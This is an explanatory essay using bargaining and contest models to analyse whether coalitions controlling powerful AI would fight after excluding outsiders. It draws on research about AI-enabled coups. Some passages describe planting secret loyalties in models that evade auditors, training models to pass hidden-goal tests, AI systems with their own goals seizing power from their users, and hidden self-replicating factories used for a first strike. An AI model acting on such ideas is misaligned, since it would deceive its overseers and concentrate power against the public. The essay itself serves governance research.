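# When controllers of powerful AI cooperate against outsiders and then face each other

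## Who the controllers are and why the problem has two stages

Advanced AI may give a few governments, companies or AI systems far more power than everyone else. AI governance researchers study how such a group could take over a country or the world, borrowing from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If the group has several members, another question is what they would do about each other once they had won.

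In a simple example, two governments and a company each control a very powerful AI. Each holds 18% of the world's resources that decide conflicts between them (weapons, computing power, money), and outsiders together hold the other 46%. One controller alone would lose to the outsiders, and so would two, with 36% between them. All three hold 54%, so together they can take what the outsiders have. Afterwards, the three have no one left to combine against, and each faces two armed rivals.

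A *controller* is whoever directs a powerful AI in practice, whether a state, a company, a faction, or an AI system acting on its own goals. If a company owns a model but a ministry decides what the model does, the ministry is the controller. An *outsider* is anyone without such control. Controllers who cooperate to keep outsiders from power or resources form an *excluding coalition*. A *settlement* is an agreed division of power or resources among the controllers that ends their contest, so a ceasefire that each side uses to rearm does not count.

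A coalition can exclude outsiders without violence. Rose Hadshar, who studies how AI could concentrate power, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that companies and states with the best AI might compete mainly by softer means, such as turning the public against their opponents or giving other powerful actors what they want in return for being left alone.

In the first stage, while outsiders can still resist, each controller wants strong partners. The second stage begins once the outsiders have lost, and the main danger left to each controller is then the strength of those partners.

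### States, companies and AI systems

Rival states are the most familiar controllers, since they already have armies and no court above them can enforce a bargain. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn that very rapid AI development might let one country, either the United States or possibly later China, dominate all the others. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson is less sure that one country could keep the technology to itself for good. He worries that refusing to sell powerful AI to hostile autocracies would only delay their access, because China would eventually build its own and sell it to them.

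Companies and factions inside one state, by contrast, already face laws, courts and a regular army. Davidson compares two routes to power in this setting. A head of state can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, but has to interfere heavily with AI developers to get exclusive use of the best systems. The head of an AI company has the best systems from the start, but has to hide any personal loyalty trained into them, and a new testing method could expose that loyalty in an old model years later. A president and a chief executive who joined forces could each supply what the other lacks, but each would also be the person best placed to bring the other down.

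Something similar could happen inside a single laboratory. Davidson thinks the staff who train a model's personality and goals are best placed to plant a secret loyalty, and that their ideal accomplices are the staff who test models for hidden goals. But if the trainers can read the testers' code, they can teach the model to pass the tests without the testers' help.

AI systems with goals of their own could also be the controllers. Several of them, built by different developers, might cooperate against humans and then have to divide what they won. An AI system might also begin as somebody's tool and become a controller later. Forethought describes people who stage a coup with AI systems they wrongly believe to be loyal, not knowing that there will be a second stage in which those systems seize power from them.

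### Doing without soldiers, officials and workers

Rulers have always needed other people to clear protesters from a square, administer a decree, and do the work that pays for both. Forethought treats this dependence as a crucial check on power and explains how AI could remove it.

The argument starts with labour. The authors estimate that by 2030, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI that outperforms top human experts, if each copy is about as efficient as a human brain. Robots controlled by such AI could take over physical work, including soldiering. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says that ordinary people's labour is valuable and that nobody can seize it from them today. Once AI can do all the same work, most people will have nothing left to withhold, and a strike would do a ruler little harm.

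A large workforce is only useful to a small group if it obeys. Forethought sees three ways for that to happen:

- Leaders push for AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. A head of state could present this as nothing more than the normal chain of command.
- Someone at a developer builds in a loyalty that auditors cannot find. AI systems that help to design their successors can then pass it on, until it reaches the systems that armies use.
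- A few people keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to themselves. They can use it to get either kind of loyalty into other people's systems.

A would-be ruler does not have to replace everyone. Davidson gives AXRP the example of a force in which 10% of the AI systems are secretly loyal to one person, which would be enough if the other 90% default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

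All of this assumes AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025, and much of it also assumes that armies and ministries have already adopted such AI. Davidson also says that a company might find it impossible to keep hidden control of an automated military, because the military would consist of hundreds of AI systems running different kinds of equipment and contractors would review the designs. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could carry out a secret coup. It is a much weaker objection to the case of a head of state who openly asks for loyal systems, and it doesn't affect the point about labour.

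### Why there would still be several controllers

This reasoning doesn't require a single winner. Forethought considers the danger much greater if one project leads the field, but still serious if several companies have similar AI. It expects the number of leading projects to fall because training costs keep rising, AI that can do AI research could widen a lead, and governments may merge projects for security. Even so, it refers to "one or a few" projects with much stronger AI than anyone else, and to one or a few people in charge inside them. On AXRP, Davidson put the number at one, two or three companies.

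When two or three companies control powerful AI, each makes it harder for the others to seize power alone. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take power, and suggests one reason is that there are many suppliers, who would all have to collude. A company planning a coup would face the same obstacle if another company's AI ran half the military. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and spread access to powerful systems, so that powerful actors can check one another. The suppliers could still collude, though, and if they did so to take power they would be an excluding coalition.

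The authors also expect that a successful coup leader could then replace every human supporter, "including their closest allies", with loyal AI. How much that threatens an ally depends on what the ally brought to the coup. A general whose soldiers have been replaced by robots, or a minister whose department is now run by AI, has no defence, but the leader has to fight, outwit or come to terms with an ally who directs a separate AI with separate weapons.

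### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Three American companies have the most capable AI models, and their scores are close. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November on its combined measure of ability, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them with 60 points. Fable 5.2 had taken the lead from the Google model with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and was also behind Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

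Outsiders can download some strong models, including Kimi, because the developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work). Estimates of how far these open-weight models trail the closed ones vary:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December | 93 days |
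| Raschka | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Average since January, as of May | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking and other cyber skills, October | 6–7 months |

The measured gap between closed and open-weight models depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index, with more than half of it now based on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best model of each kind widened from 3 points to 12. These comparisons cover only models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

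A lead of a few months is short if progress is steady, but it could be long if AI starts to speed up its own development. Downloading a model does not make someone a controller in the full sense, because few people can pay for the computing power to run millions of copies. There are at least three candidate companies at the front but only one candidate state, the United States, with China some months behind.

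### Reasoning from the last stage to the first

Game theorists analyze problems with stages by *backward induction*. They work out what the players would do at the last stage, then what they would do one stage earlier if they foresaw this.

The last stage can end in four ways for the two governments and the company. They may go to *war*. One may remove the others by surprise, or through a lead too large to resist, and become the *one survivor* with little fighting. They may keep an *armed balance*, in which nobody attacks because an attacker would lose too much, and everybody keeps paying for weapons. Or they may reach a *settlement*.

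If the shares from the opening example also represent wealth, the world is worth 100 and each controller starts with 18. Beating the outsiders destroys 10, leaving the three controllers 90 to divide or fight over. The losses in this table are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

| How the last stage ends | Destroyed or spent on arms, out of 90 | What each controller can expect |
|---|---|---|
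| Settlement with equal shares | 0 | 30 |
| One survivor, equal chances | 6 | 28 (one chance in three of 84) |
| Armed balance | 30 | 20 |
| War, equal chances | 45 | 15 (one chance in three of 45) |

A controller that stays out of the coalition keeps 18. If all three expect a settlement, they join. If they expect war, they stay out, even though they could easily beat the outsiders, because war would leave each with 15. If they expect an armed balance, joining is barely worthwhile. If they expect only one of them to survive, joining looks attractive on average, but each has a two-in-three chance of losing everything, so a cautious controller might refuse.

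If everyone can see in advance which of the three controllers will survive, the other two expect to gain nothing and refuse to join. The coalition needs all three, so it never forms. A controller that is plainly the strongest may therefore have trouble finding partners, unless it can convince them that it will not turn on them later.

The result also depends on what happens to a controller that refuses to join. If it expects its share to shrink from 18 to 12 while it waits, it does better to join, even if joining leads to a war worth only 15 to it. A coalition can therefore hold together because its members fear falling behind, even if they all expect to fight each other later.

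Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put an argument of this kind to Davidson. A company head who trains a secretly loyal AI has learned that AI can hide its loyalties. If there is a one in twenty chance that this AI has hidden goals of its own, a coup might hand power to the AI, and someone who already lives well might not take that risk. Davidson was not convinced at first, because a company that planned to release the system anyway has already accepted most of the danger. But Davidson granted that a coup would probably mean pushing the AI into the military faster than competitors do with theirs, and that a company worried about hidden goals would hesitate to do so.

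Backward induction assumes that the players agree on what the last stage will look like, but people caught up in a coup often don't. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups through expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince each unit that the others have already joined them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefers the old government. Expectations among controllers who are unsure of one another could shift just as suddenly. If all three expect a settlement to last, each has a reason to keep it, but if two come to believe that the third is about to strike, they have a reason to strike first.

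## The view that the victors will fight because they cannot bind themselves

War destroys things that both sides want, and leaders usually know this before they start. If two rivals could agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce, they could share what the fighting would have destroyed. Political scientists therefore ask why rivals fail to agree. The same question applies to controllers who have beaten the outsiders together and now have everything to divide. Pessimists expect them to fight, because no promise will bind whoever becomes strongest.

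### The divisions that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, stated this puzzle clearly using the *bargaining model of war*. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Each side loses c by fighting, whoever wins. The expected payoff from war is therefore p − c for A and 1 − p − c for B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between those limits to fighting. This *bargaining range* is 2c wide, so it exists whenever c is above zero.

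In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 however they agree, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Splits that both sides prefer to fighting still exist when one side is stronger. If A has an 80% chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, both do better with any split that gives A between 70% and 90%. The weaker side gets poor terms, but it would expect even less from fighting.

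Fearon assumes that leaders like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. He thinks most leaders do, and mentions Hitler as a possible exception. Someone willing to join a coup to win the whole world might be another.

### Why bargaining can still fail

One of Fearon's three explanations is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own weapons and resolve that the other does not, and each can gain by exaggerating its strength or resolve. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can give them both that much. Talking may not help, because neither has a reason to believe the other's boasts, and showing proof may give away an advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia thought it was much stronger than Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria.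 Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them, but explaining the plan to the Russians could have ruined it.

Controllers who have just fought on the same side should know more about each other than Russia knew about Japan, but they may still know too little about each other's AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025) points out that satellites can show how many data centres a rival has, but not which algorithms run inside them. Developers may also start keeping their best models to themselves for longer.

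Fearon's next explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. He describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The problem arises even though each understands the other perfectly. Repeated dealings can keep traders honest because a cheated trader can refuse to trade again, but they don't help here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

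The remaining explanation is that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this the least convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns. They can also hold lotteries, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even when a prize cannot be divided, the obstacle to peace is still commitment. Suppose two controllers both want sole command of an AI system worth 1 to whoever holds it. Each is equally likely to win a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 0.4 to each of them, and a coin toss is worth 0.5. They should toss the coin, but the loser will still have an army and may fight anyway. Powell argues that leaders who love gambling face the same problem, since they too should prefer a lottery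 with the same odds as war and no destruction, if they could trust each other to accept the result.

Powell also doubts that private information can explain long wars. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength well, yet many of these wars continue. Learning more about an opponent does not always bring peace either. During 1939, Britain grew more confident that it understood what Hitler wanted, and concluded that it would rather fight than let him have it.

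### When power shifts too fast

Powell's main argument is that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in all of Fearon's commitment problems. An example with invented numbers shows how.

A and B divide benefits worth 1 in every period, forever. Each values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so all the benefits together are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. B would win a war today with probability 0.5. But A's AI is improving faster, and from the next period on B's chance will be only 0.2. War would do each side damage worth 0.1 in every period, or 1 in total.

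Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.0 to B. After the shift, it will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.0, or 0.1 per period. Fearon assumes that A makes all the demands and B can only accept or fight, so after the shift A will concede only 0.1 per period. Before the shift, the most A can give B is the entire flow for one period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9 to B, less than half the expected value of fighting now.

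War today is worth 4.0 to A as well, or 0.4 per period, so both sides would do better than war if B permanently received a share between 0.4 and 0.6. An equal split would give each of them 5.0. But once A is stronger, it can cut B's share to 0.1, and B will have to accept. Even if A sincerely wants to promise not to do this, B has no reason to rely on the promise unless something could make A keep it, such as an enforcer AI (a system that the rivals build together and empower to hold them to their agreement).

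In this model B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon stresses this point about the declining side. B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept 0.1, A would have to offer more, and B would not need to attack in the first period.

The figure of 1.9 depends on A dictating the terms. Powell's condition for war allows B a better deal. After the shift, A could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.0 by fighting, so A could be trusted to leave B at most 3.0. Peace could then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7 to B, still less than 4.0.

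Powell's condition compares the growth in what the rising side can secure by force with what the two sides save by keeping the peace. A can secure 4.0 now and 7.0 in the next period. The 7.0 is worth 6.3 now, so the growth is 2.3. Keeping the peace saves 10 − 4.0 − 4.0 = 2.0. Because the growth exceeds the saving, no promise that A would later keep is enough to satisfy B. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) had already shown that several existing explanations of coups, long civil wars and preventive wars rely on the same mechanism.

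With these better terms, B comes close to choosing peace in the example. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.12 per period instead of 0.1, peace could be worth up to 3.88 to B and fighting only 3.8. If A dictates the terms, war would have to reduce each side's payoff by 0.4 per period before B would wait. The argument that the victors will fight therefore depends heavily on how they bargain, as well as on how fast power shifts.

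The result no longer holds if B's chance of winning falls slowly, for example to 0.2 in steps of 0.06, even on the harsh assumption that A dictates the terms.

| Period | B's chance of winning | Value of fighting to B | Share that keeps B at peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| 6 onwards | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

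B ends up just as weak as it does after the sudden shift, but A can compensate B for each step of the decline as it happens. A gives away most of the flow for five periods and still gets 6.0 in total, compared with 4.0 from a war. With the sudden shift, A would have to give B 3.1 in the first period, when there is only 1 to give. Starting from an even balance, A can compensate B for a fall of at most about 0.067 in one period.

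Whether a bargain can work depends on how much A can hand over before the shift in power is complete. If B declines over thirty years, A can pay with thirty years of income. If B declines over six months because A's AI has begun to design its own successors, A can pay only six months of income and must promise the rest. The pessimistic view therefore depends on rapid progress, and how fast a lead in AI grows is an empirical question.

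OscarD thinks AI progress could be fast enough to give one country a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to defeat all the others with acceptable losses, and estimates that a country that alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have a better than even chance of gaining one. No foreign government could then punish that country for breaking earlier treaties. Its rivals might gladly accept its superintelligence if they could be sure of a share in the wealth, but without that assurance they have a reason to attack while they still can. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AI for itself, as well as to deny them to a rival.

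A rising controller can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its own rise. Fearon notes that A may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this removes B's reason to attack. European diplomats had a custom of this kind, called compensation, under which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. In the example, A could give B enough computing power to keep B's chance of winning at 0.44 instead of 0.2.

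The history of preventive war is also a reason for some caution about the model. Before the First World War, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war in 1914, but he doubts that it would have caused the war by itself.

### Striking first and dividing the spoils

Power can also shift suddenly when neither side is growing. Suppose each of two equal controllers would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.35 if the other did, and that war does each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize. A surprise attack is then worth 0.55 to either of them. Peace would have to give each at least 0.55, but their shares can't add up to more than 1. Fearon shows that no division is safe from attack once the difference in the chance of winning between striking first and striking second (0.30 here) exceeds the combined damage from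 war (0.20). Powell explains this as another shift in power, because a controller that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first.

Fearon doubts that advantages this large have often caused wars. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that July. He thinks a smaller advantage is more typical, and that it narrows the bargaining range without closing it. If a controller's chance of winning were 0.55 when attacking first and 0.45 when attacking second, each controller would accept any share between 0.45 and 0.55. Without any advantage in going first, the range would be 0.4 to 0.6. A narrower range leaves less room for error if the two sides misjudge each other. Controllers whose weapons are only a few months old would not have the long experience of peace that Fearon cites for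 1914.

The victors must also divide what they took from the outsiders, and some of it, such as chip factories and data centres, will give its holder further power. A victor that concedes these will find the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

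Yet this danger is smaller than it looks. Powell describes Fearon's result that two states can transfer territory little by little and never fight, if each transfer changes the odds of winning only slightly. War becomes possible when transferring a single item, such as a mountain pass, causes a large jump in those odds. Powell calculates that the jump must be at least 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the side making the concessions also holds the bargaining power. By this reasoning, controllers could trade data centres in small lots without much danger, but would find it harder to agree on who gets the only factory that makes the best chips.

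### Costly peace and internal factions

Powell adds a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Armed rivals must spend money on weapons in every period of peace. Suppose weapons consume 0.3 of the flow, shared equally between A and B, while a war would destroy 0.2 of it for good and leave the winner with no one to arm against. Armed peace then gives each side 0.35 per period, while a war that either side is equally likely to win gives each an average of 0.4. President Eisenhower raised a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An armed balance among controllers could therefore be stable from month to month and still end in war if they expected to go on paying for it forever.

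Most of these models also treat each side as a single mind, which few controllers would be. Powell shows how a ruling faction might choose a war that is bad for its own country. Suppose whichever faction is in power takes 0.9 of what the country has and leaves 0.1 to the other. Peace gives the country half the world, but the ruling faction has only an even chance of staying in power, so it expects 0.25. War has an even chance of success and destroys a tenth of the prize, which lowers the country's expected share to 0.45. If victory would raise the ruling faction's chance of staying in power to 0.9, it expects about 0.37 from war and prefers to fight. The two factions together would do better with peace, but the rival faction cannot credibly promise to look after the ruling faction if it loses power.

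A president who came to power with the help of a company's AI, and who fears the company will change sides, might reason the same way about a foreign war.

### Many controllers and a first strike

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, applies similar reasoning to a world with many controllers. Herd assumes that developers solve alignment, meaning that they can get AI to pursue the goals people intend. They will then probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across the board, to follow its owners' orders. Herd expects progress to be gradual enough that no owner can easily carry out a *pivotal act*, an action that stops everyone else from building AGI. Sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring the whole world might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. More and more people would therefore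 control AGI that can improve itself.

Herd compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, played only once. Each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone attacks than if no one does. An owner could tell an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and use them to develop greater intelligence and new weapons. Whoever did this first would probably win, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

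The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of controllers. If each has a 2% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one attacks that year is about 6% with three controllers and about 33% with twenty.

One of several objections from readers of the post was that the argument contradicts itself. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and stay on top, its attack is a pivotal act, and pivotal acts are not so difficult after all. If pivotal acts are too difficult, the attacker cannot stop new rivals from appearing and replacing it. One reply was that a pivotal act can be hard and still succeed, and that leaders may put it off because it is bloody and dangerous, though it may become bloodier the longer they wait. This resolves the contradiction, but the argument then works only if an attack looks too risky early on and attractive later.

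Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage. The reader thought biotechnology came closest to giving them one, but that other kinds of conflict might be quite different. In Fearon's terms, Herd's argument requires the gain from striking first to exceed the combined losses from war. The post describes possible methods of attack but doesn't estimate either quantity. Hidden factories would also worsen the problem of private information, since no controller could be sure how strong the others were.

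Another objection was that every controller would have superhuman AI advisers, which should warn their owners of any disaster they foresee and look for a cooperative way to avoid it. Good advice would help with misjudgement, but it would not by itself solve a commitment problem. In the example of shifting power, B attacks because it understands the situation perfectly. An adviser would have to find a bargain that A could not later break.

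One reader also questioned the claim that more controllers mean more danger. A nuclear power considering an attack must think about how all the others would respond, and a larger group of potential defenders might deter it better. They can deter it only if they would survive a first strike and be willing to respond.

Herd partly conceded some of these points. Herd revised the post to say that the first attacker "probably wins", where an earlier version had no "probably". Herd also came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before fully self-improving AGI spread, even at considerable risk. This largely reverses the second step of the original argument and moves the danger to an earlier date. Herd accepted that humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, but thought it could not do so indefinitely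 unless the AI systems devised ways to cooperate that no human had thought of. Herd thought none of the readers' proposed solutions seemed workable, and hoped instead that the first leaders to see such AI would agree to halt its spread and share its benefits.

These concessions matter for an excluding coalition because it would keep the number of controllers small. Herd himself mentions a collective pivotal act by a few controllers with similar values as one of the better hopes. Such a group would avoid the growing number of rivals that makes the original argument bleak, but its members would still have to coexist.

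### Nuclear weapons and beliefs about a lead

The destruction a war would cause may be the best reason to doubt the pessimistic view, at least for states with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not free such states from the danger of annihilation. An attacker would need to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop the remaining ones from reaching their targets, without ever having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade. In the example of shifting power, A would still become stronger, but B could make any war so destructive that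 A would have to treat B with care.

Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. If B expects A to find a way to disarm it soon, B may attack, even if Fearon is right that this is impossible. Miles Brundage gives a similar warning. Nuclear weapons would also protect only controllers that have them. A company with the most capable AI and no nuclear weapons would have to rely on a state's arsenal, and that state might be a rival.

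## Why expecting a later fight weakens an alliance: theory and experiments

Controllers who expect to fight each other after beating the outsiders have less reason to beat them. Each will have to spend part of its winnings on the next fight and may lose the rest. If each therefore puts less into the joint effort, the coalition may lose to outsiders it could have defeated. In economic models this effect is so strong that *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2008) treats the existence of alliances as a puzzle.

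### Two allies against a third player

Economists study this problem with a *contest*, a model in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. In the most common version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If A spends 30, B spends 20 and C spends 50, A wins with probability 0.3. Effort can stand for money, weapons or computing time, as long as it is measured in the same unit as the prize, v.

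Suppose A, B and C each compete alone. If total effort is T, one more unit from A raises A's chance of winning by about (T − A's effort)/T². A keeps adding effort until another unit raises its expected winnings (its chance of winning times v) by only 1. For three equal players, this happens when each puts in 2v/9. Each then wins one time in three, for an expected net gain of v/3 − 2v/9 = v/9, or about 0.11v. Their combined effort equals two-thirds of the value of the prize.

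Let A and B be controllers who ally against C, the outsiders acting together. If the alliance wins, A and B will fight a second contest for the whole prize, worth v. Backward induction starts with that second contest. Two equal players would each spend v/4 and win half the time, so each would expect a net payoff of v/2 − v/4 = v/4. Beating C is therefore worth only v/4 to each ally, while winning is worth the full v to C.

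One more unit of effort from A raises the alliance's chance of winning by (C's effort)/T², and A values victory at v/4. One more unit from C raises C's chance by (the allies' effort)/T², and C values victory at v. Each side adds effort until one more unit returns exactly 1, so C exerts four times as much effort as the two allies together. The allies exert v/25 in total and C exerts 4v/25, so the alliance wins one time in five. If A and B contribute equally, each expects 0.2 × v/4 − v/50 = 0.03v, about a quarter of what it would expect if it fought alone. C expects 0.64v.

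Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, compare this with an alliance whose members can rely on each other to split the prize equally. Beating C is then worth v/2 to each ally. Together they spend v/9, C spends 2v/9, and the alliance wins one time in three. Each ally expects v/9, which is no better than fighting alone. The agreement avoids the second fight, but A still gains as much from a unit of B's effort as from a unit of its own, so it would rather B made the effort, which economists call *free-riding*. If A and B could also bind themselves to the effort that is best for them jointly, they would together spend v/4, as much as C, and each would expect v/8.

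| Arrangement between A and B | Their joint effort | C's effort | Chance that C loses | Each of A and B expects | C expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.44v | 0.22v | 2/3 | 0.11v | 0.11v |
| Alliance, then a fight | 0.04v | 0.16v | 1/5 | 0.03v | 0.64v |
| Alliance, then an equal split | 0.11v | 0.22v | 1/3 | 0.11v | 0.44v |
| Alliance with agreed effort, then an equal split | 0.25v | 0.25v | 1/2 | 0.125v | 0.25v |

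Agreeing only on effort would not help A and B if they still fought each other afterwards. They would spend more, C would respond by spending more, and each ally would expect slightly less than 0.03v. C does better against every alliance in the table than in a free-for-all, because A and B spend less when allied.

Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, reached the same conclusion under different assumptions. In their model, cost rises with the square of effort, so the figures are less extreme. Each of three equally strong players expects about 0.22 of the prize when fighting alone and 0.15 when allied with a player it will have to fight later. Across all possible distributions of strength among the three, they found that an alliance sometimes benefits one of the two allies but never both. The allies' combined payoff always falls, and the third player always gains.

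In another version of the model, the allies like each other's aims. If A gets some satisfaction from B's victory, the two have less to fight about later. The alliance still leaves both worse off, although the loss shrinks to nothing as their aims become identical. This is discouraging for Seth Herd's hope that a few controllers with similar values might act together, because in the model similar values reduce the damage from an alliance but give the controllers no reason to form one.

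The problem remains even when the outsider is weak. Suppose C gets only a quarter as much force from each unit of effort as A or B does. In a free-for-all, A and B would put in so much effort that C would not compete, and A and B would each expect a payoff of 0.25v. If A and B instead ally against C but expect to fight each other later, they reduce their effort so much that C finds it worth competing and wins half the time. Each ally's expected payoff falls to about 0.09v.

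These results depend on A and B being free to spend as little as they like. A controller under attack may not have that freedom, and several of the model's other assumptions also fit AI controllers badly.

### What can make an alliance pay

Free-riding matters less when nobody has much effort to hold back. Konrad and Kovenock show that intermediate budget limits can overcome the disadvantages of an alliance. Suppose each of three equal players has an army of fixed strength that costs nothing extra to use, and the stronger side always wins. If they all fight alone, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If two ally, they are certain to beat the third and then have an even chance against each other, so each expects 0.5v instead of 0.33v, even though they know they will fight. The two governments and the company in the opening example are in this position, because together they can be sure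 of winning.

The alliance's advantage depends on its being certain to beat the third player. If all three players are equally strong and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, two allies beat the third player two times in three, and each ally then wins half of the second fights. Each ally's overall chance of winning is therefore one in three, the same as it would be alone. An alliance therefore gains most when combining forces takes its members past a threshold, such as being able to disable an opponent's defences completely.

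Konrad and Morath (2024), in *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, study a harder version of the problem, in which each group member has a fixed budget that it cannot save and the others cannot see. A member can use its budget to help the group win a prize or to fight its partners over that prize. The group still often wins. Sometimes all the members contribute, and sometimes there are volunteers who each contribute enough for the group to win without anyone else's help.

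Computing power resembles such a budget. Unused data centre time can't be saved for later, and because a new chip factory takes years to build, each controller in a contest that lasts months has roughly the computers it started with. A controller can still hold back from the joint effort by using its computing time to improve its own models, which its partners would have trouble detecting.

An alliance can also benefit its members if their efforts complement each other. Esteban and Sákovics describe earlier models by Skaperdas and by Tan and Wang, in which each player's effort is fixed and players always form an alliance if two allies are stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths. Esteban and Sákovics object that free-riding can wipe out this advantage when players choose how much effort to make.

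Suppose that, in the contest for v, each unit of effort counts double when A and B use it together. If they will split the prize equally, each now expects 0.19v, compared with 0.11v alone. If they will fight over it afterwards, each still expects only 0.06v. Joint effort would have to count more than five times as much as separate effort before an alliance that expected a fight left A and B better off than no alliance.

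A head of state and an AI company plausibly complement each other in this way. Two companies with similar models would gain only more computers to run them on. The most attractive partners may therefore be unlike each other, but even they need a credible way to divide the spoils unless the advantage is enormous.

The remaining remedy is to divide the prize between the allies in proportion to the effort each contributes. This removes free-riding, because each ally's expected payoff depends on its own effort just as it would if it fought alone. A and B go back to spending 2v/9 each, and C's chance of winning falls from two-thirds to one-third. The allies gain nothing, since each expects v/9 whether or not they are allied, but C's expected payoff falls from 0.44v to 0.11v. How controllers plan to divide the prize can therefore affect outsiders more than it affects the controllers.

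Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, find a small gain from such a rule in a model where the prize is not fixed. Each player divides its resources between weapons and production, and winners take only what the loser did not spend on weapons. If three equal players do not ally, they spend two-thirds of all resources on weapons, and each expects 9/81 of the total. If two of them ally, keep what they have, and share the third player's remaining wealth in proportion to their contributions, each ally expects 10/81 and the third player expects 25/81. All three do better because they spend only four-ninths of all resources on weapons.

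In *Brothers in arms*, they then add rivalry between the allies and get nearly the opposite result. Allies who distrust each other commit more to the joint fight, free-ride less and are more likely to win. The weaker ally commits a larger proportion of its resources than the stronger one does. But rivalry also makes the alliance less likely to survive.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the models differ on whether effort in the first fight still matters afterward. In the contest for v, effort used against C gives no advantage in the second fight. In Niou and Zeigler's model, a member's military contribution also determines its strength inside the alliance, so an ally that holds back is vulnerable to its partner.

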